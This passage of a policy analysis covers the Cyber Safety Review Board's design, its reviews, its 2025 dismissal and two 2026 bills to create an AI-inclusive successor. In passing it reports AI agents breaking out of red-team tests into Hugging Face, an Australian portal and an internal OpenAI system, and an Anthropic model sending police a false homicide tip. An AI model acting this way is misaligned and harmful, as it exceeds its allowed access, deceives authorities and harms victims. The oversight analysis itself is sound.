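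The transport board's rules keep its conclusions, but not its factual material, out of lawsuits for damages. An AI law could make a similar compromise by protecting a developer's analysis of the cause and its engineers' statements to investigators, while still letting victims demand the logs in court. A developer would then lose less by admitting, for example, that its staff had underestimated an early alarm.

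## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills to replace it

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body to investigate the most serious computer break-ins. The board finished three reviews before the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. Eighteen months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided what outside investigators could see. Members of Congress have since introduced two bills to create a successor that would also deal with AI.

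### Part-time members and borrowed staff

Biden signed the order after the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to popular network software and got into at least nine federal agencies. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order. He later advised the board's chair, became a member and held a senior post at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board*, Greene (2025) describes how the board worked and which parts of the design he now regrets.

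The drafters modeled the new board loosely on the transport board but left out much of what makes the transport board strong. The new board had no statute establishing it, no full-time members and no power to issue subpoenas. Under the order, the homeland security secretary convened the board, so its members could not open an inquiry themselves. CISA provided its staff and money, and the board's recommendations went to the secretary through CISA's director.

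The members came from government and industry. The Pentagon, the Justice Department, the NSA, the FBI and CISA all had seats. According to the reference article *Cyber Safety Review Board*, the board had 15 members at the end, including the chair, Robert Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security, and Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google. People like Adkins know how large computer systems fail, which few officials do, but they work for companies such a board may have to investigate, or for those companies' competitors.

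Members often had to step aside because of such conflicts. Adkins, the deputy chair, took no part in the review of Microsoft, which competes with Google in cloud computing. A review of a large technology company could therefore lose several of the members who understood it best. Greene notes that the board could bring in outside experts for a single review but could not easily give them a vote, and he wants it to be able to appoint temporary voting members.

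Others saw early that the board's legal basis was weak. In 2023 the department sent Congress a draft law, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), that would have made the board permanent and had its outside members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. Congress did not pass it. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) noted that the board rested only on an executive order, and argued that only a body protected from both changes of government and commercial pressure could study these risks over many years. Herr (2024) was more patient. A year before the board ended, he reminded a Senate committee that the first American body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s and took its present form only in the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence.

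### Log4j and Lapsus$

Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but the administration instead gave it a newer problem, a flaw in Log4j. Many programs use this free software to record what they do, and an attacker could take over a computer by getting one of them to record a specially written line of text. The subject suited a new board without legal powers because volunteers maintain Log4j in public and anyone can read its code. The board recommended better reporting and monitoring of threats, and changes in how organisations approach security.

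The second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with simple tricks. For example, the hackers persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card the hackers controlled, which let them receive the victim's login codes. The board recommended better security at phone companies and login methods that such tricks cannot defeat.

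Greene now thinks the Lapsus$ review was a poor choice, even though the recommendations were good. The industry already knew the group well, many others had written about it, and the board had no special access to the facts. He would have the board review only specific incidents with very serious consequences, and only when it can learn something that companies and researchers cannot. By that standard, the Log4j review only just qualifies, and the third review, of a break-in at Microsoft, is the only finished one that clearly does.

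Greene's standard would leave the board without a case for long periods, which he accepts. The members could go back to their other jobs, but the support staff would need other work. He suggests copying the transport board, whose staff spend the time between accidents checking whether anyone has followed their recommendations, studying trends and running training courses.

### The Microsoft review

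In May and June 2023, hackers working for China read the emails of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm that a person had logged in, which let them forge that confirmation for other people's accounts. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open company and government accounts too. According to Greene, the key gave the hackers access to practically any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

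The State Department noticed the intrusion because it was paying for detailed activity records that many other customers did not have, and it alerted Microsoft, which had not detected it.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and had stopped in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

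The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company said that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when one of its systems crashed. It later realised that it had no evidence that the file had contained the key, but it did not correct the explanation on its website until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board's report, published in April 2024, judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board made this harsh judgment even though it had relied on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation and several of its members worked in the same industry.

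Microsoft did not dispute the main findings. A month after the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, directed all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

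Greene regards this as proof that a board less than three years old could change the behaviour of one of the world's most valuable companies. He advised the chair during the review, so he is partly judging his own work. Microsoft had also already announced a security programme in November 2023. Still, the timing and content of Nadella's directive suggest that the report made a difference. It is less clear how much the report improved Microsoft's products. In July 2025 Chinese groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint to break into organisations around the world.

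Microsoft also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because the US government is one of its largest customers. A company that sells little to the government could have refused to answer, and the board could have done nothing about it. Greene therefore wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with officials outside the board approving each use. He expects the board would rarely need this power once companies knew it existed. He asks the administration to grant it, but only Congress could create a new power to subpoena private companies.

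### Salt Typhoon and the dismissal

The board's fourth review was about Salt Typhoon, the industry's name for a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. Greene was a member by then. The review had barely begun when the administration changed.

On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees. He wrote in a memorandum that he did this to eliminate the misuse of resources and ensure that the department's activities put national security first. The memorandum contained no specific criticism of the cyber board.

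Neither reason fits this board well. Its members had other jobs, so dismissing them saved little money, and they were investigating Chinese espionage in American phone networks, which is a matter of national security. But Huffman dismissed the members of every such committee at once, so it is less likely that he was trying to stop this particular review. A new administration may also reasonably want its own advisers, though this one had appointed none to the board by September 2025, when Greene wrote his essay.

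The administration repealed some of Biden's other orders on computer security but kept the one that set up the board, which Greene takes as a sign that the board could return. A later secretary could appoint new members without asking Congress. The board's three finished reports also survive, but it lost its members before it finished reviewing the phone network hacks, so the public never got its account of how the hackers got in or what the companies could have done to stop them.

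In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to bring the board back. They complained that the board's dismissal had "undermined cyber defense preparations" across the country, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) lists SolarWinds among the incidents the board had examined, but the board never published a review of that incident.

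### Why victims feared CISA

Greene calls placing the board beside CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. CISA mainly helps organisations under attack. Its specialists need victims to tell them quickly what the hackers have reached and which defences failed, and this information is often embarrassing. The board investigated what victims had done wrong and published its findings. Because CISA supported the board and passed on its recommendations, companies saw the two as one organisation.

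This caused trouble in late 2024, when CISA was still helping the phone companies remove the Salt Typhoon hackers. The companies worried that whatever they told CISA's specialists would go straight to the board. Greene spent much of his time until he left on January 20 assuring them, in public and in private, that it would not. He was astonished that they were more comfortable sharing such information with agencies that investigate crimes and gather intelligence than with one whose only job is defence.

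Greene worked at CISA at the time, so he has an interest in defending it. But he also drafted the order that caused the problem, and people seldom invent criticism of their own work. He does not report that CISA improperly shared anything, or that a company withheld a particular fact. The fear alone was harmful, because an hour's hesitation during an attack can give the hackers time to get further.

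Part of the problem was timing. Greene now thinks a board should wait until the victim has contained the attack, because an inquiry takes staff away from the response and makes companies more guarded. Waiting is easier with plane crashes, which are over before investigators arrive, than with cyberattacks, and it could be difficult with AI agents too. The first warnings at OpenAI came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a board that waited for a clear end might have missed the chance to preserve early records.

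Greene's first remedy is for the board's charter to make clear that it has no special access to what other agencies learn while helping victims. The second is to move the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. The case for that move looks weaker than it did in 2025, because in June 2026 the national cyber director was among the officials who told the US testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. A review board in the same office might also be told to stop publishing.

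### The two bills compared

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on September 24, 2026, a day after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. The Australian prime minister said that the company had reported the break-in by emailing a general government address (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey argues that the public cannot depend on companies "with little incentive to disclose their failures" for a full account of what went wrong.

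Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on November 18. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Torres had already planned a bill to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into law in July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. He told MeriTalk that the government should have "an automatic process" for investigating such events, whether they were attacks or accidents.

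The table's information on Markey's bill comes from Johnson's article and ExecutiveGov. Its information on the ROOT CAUSE Act comes from Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. "Not mentioned" means that these accounts do not cover a point, though the bill itself may.

| Feature | Old board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
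| Host body | Department of Homeland Security, with support from CISA | None; an independent board that coordinates with the commerce secretary | CISA |
| Appointment | Seats for named agencies; the secretary chose the outside members | Five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five years; at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest; who appoints is not mentioned |
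| Subpoena | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Trigger for an inquiry | The secretary convened the board | A major incident; who decides is not mentioned | A majority vote of the board, using published criteria |
| Publication | Published all three finished reviews | Must publish findings and recommendations | Not mentioned |
| Near misses | No separate programme | May investigate them; also a voluntary, anonymised reporting system | Not mentioned |
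| Liability | Could not punish anyone | Reviews assign no legal fault or liability | Reviews assign no civil or criminal liability |
| Funding | CISA's budget | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Markey's bill would give the board subpoena power and take it out of CISA, which would correct the two faults that Greene considers most serious. It also provides for technical staff such as engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. The anonymised reporting system for near misses resembles the one that NASA runs for pilots. Individuals as well as organisations could use it, so an engineer might report a near miss that her employer preferred to keep quiet. But if only a few people at a company knew about an incident, the company could probably guess who had reported it.

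The ROOT CAUSE Act would clearly improve on the old board in one way, because the members would vote on whether to open an inquiry and the criteria would be public. If they ignored a major incident, Congress could ask them which criterion the incident had failed to meet. A vote still falls short of the automatic process that Torres wanted in 2024, because a majority could decide not to investigate a powerful company.

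But the act would again put the investigators inside the agency that helps victims. The act's rules on access to information and the protection of sensitive material might keep investigations separate from that help. For example, Congress could bar CISA's incident response teams from giving the board any information without the victim's consent. Companies might not trust such a barrier. Information-sharing protections already applied to what they told CISA before the Salt Typhoon review, and those protections did not reassure them.

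A practical advantage of choosing CISA is that the board could start work fairly soon, because the agency already has offices, secure systems and specialists. An independent board would have to find these itself and might wait years for Congress to fund it, as the chemical board did.

A board inside CISA would have to compete for money with the agency's other work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators want to give CISA about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027 and protect its staffing. Hostile legislators might overlook a small board in a budget of that size, but a CISA director could also cut it without attracting much attention. A separate appropriation would be easier for opponents to attack but harder for an official to reduce quietly.

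### Would either bill have prevented the dismissal?

If Markey's bill had been law in January 2025, Huffman could not have dismissed the members with a memorandum, because they would not have belonged to one of his department's advisory committees. The president could still have dismissed them. The published accounts of the bill mention five-year terms but no limit on dismissal, and a fixed term alone does not normally stop a president from dismissing someone early.

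A written limit on removing members would probably have made the January 2025 dismissals unlawful, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* such a limit would give members of a board with subpoena power little protection.

The bill would still have reduced the damage. The board, its staff and its subpoena power would have remained, and the staff could have continued to collect evidence on Salt Typhoon. The president could have filled no more than three of the five seats with members of his own party, and the Senate would have had to confirm each new member. These requirements would have slowed an attempt to pack the board with loyalists, but also an honest attempt to rebuild it. A president who wanted no board could have left the seats empty.

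The ROOT CAUSE Act would probably have made less difference. If the homeland security secretary or CISA's director appoints the members, that official could normally dismiss them too, much as Huffman did. The department would still have had a legal duty to maintain a board, and members of Congress could have asked about the empty seats during regular oversight, but they would have struggled to make the department fill the seats quickly.

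Neither bill, as its sponsors and the press describe it, would have prevented the dismissal of the board's members in January 2025. Congress could address the problem more directly by protecting unfinished reviews as well as members. A law could require the staff to preserve the evidence, and to give Congress a factual report within a set time if the board no longer has enough members to vote. An administration that wanted to end an inquiry would then gain less by dismissing the members.

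### An incident inside a developer

The old board investigated attacks that had harmed companies and government agencies. With AI agents, the most useful warning may come before anyone outside the company is affected. For example, if the agents that took over one of OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026 had never left the company's network, the takeover might still have been a useful warning.

Markey's board might be able to investigate such a case. According to ExecutiveGov, the board's remit would cover major incidents in federal civilian systems and in non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. A developer's own computers are non-federal systems, and the word "particularly" does not limit the remit to critical infrastructure. Johnson describes a narrower remit, covering AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. If Johnson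 is right, the board might lack authority even over the Hugging Face break-in, unless it treated a platform for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure.

The board would have a better case under the provisions on near misses. It could argue that the agents had come close to doing serious damage outside, because they had seized an internal system and could reach the internet. It could then subpoena the agents' transcripts, the messages between the staff on call and records of the decision to restart the tests.

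The board would have to know about the incident before it could subpoena information about it. Reporting would be voluntary, and a developer that had kept the problem inside its own network would have little reason to report it. An employee might report it instead, or the board might learn of it from one of the new state or federal reporting channels.

The ROOT CAUSE board's remit looks broader in one respect, because it would cover major cyber incidents affecting American organisations such as OpenAI, including attacks linked to AI. The board's published criteria would determine whether agents' misuse of their developer's own computers counts as a major incident. It might not if CISA's usual concern with threats to national security and infrastructure shapes the criteria. The board would have no subpoena power, so it would have to ask the developer for the evidence, as METR did. The developer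 would be both the victim and the organisation under examination, which would give it two reasons to be careful about what it handed over.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could exclude these cases. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous system, but Broadband Breakfast reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test. Published accounts of the two review board bills don't indicate a similar exception, but a developer could easily ask for one while Congress is revising the text.

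Both boards would also deal mainly with computer security. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, or sabotaged its developer's safety research without breaking into anything, could fall outside their remit. The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police could also fall outside it.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Luttrell did not seek re-election, so another member of Congress would then have to reintroduce the ROOT CAUSE Act.

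Markey's bill should have better chances in a Democratic Congress. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would then have to sign a law creating an investigator that his officials do not control. The ROOT CAUSE Act already has support from both parties and gives the administration less to object to. Negotiators may therefore prefer its design, perhaps adding subpoena power or a duty to publish from Markey's bill.

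Democrats can begin investigating without a new law. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats plan to examine the break-ins that AI models carried out during testing, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. They could obtain records from OpenAI and Anthropic long before a new board had hired any engineers. But a committee has few technical staff and many other subjects to cover, and its members gain more attention from confronting a chief executive than from reading transcripts. An engineer may also be less candid with politicians who are drafting new rules for her employer.
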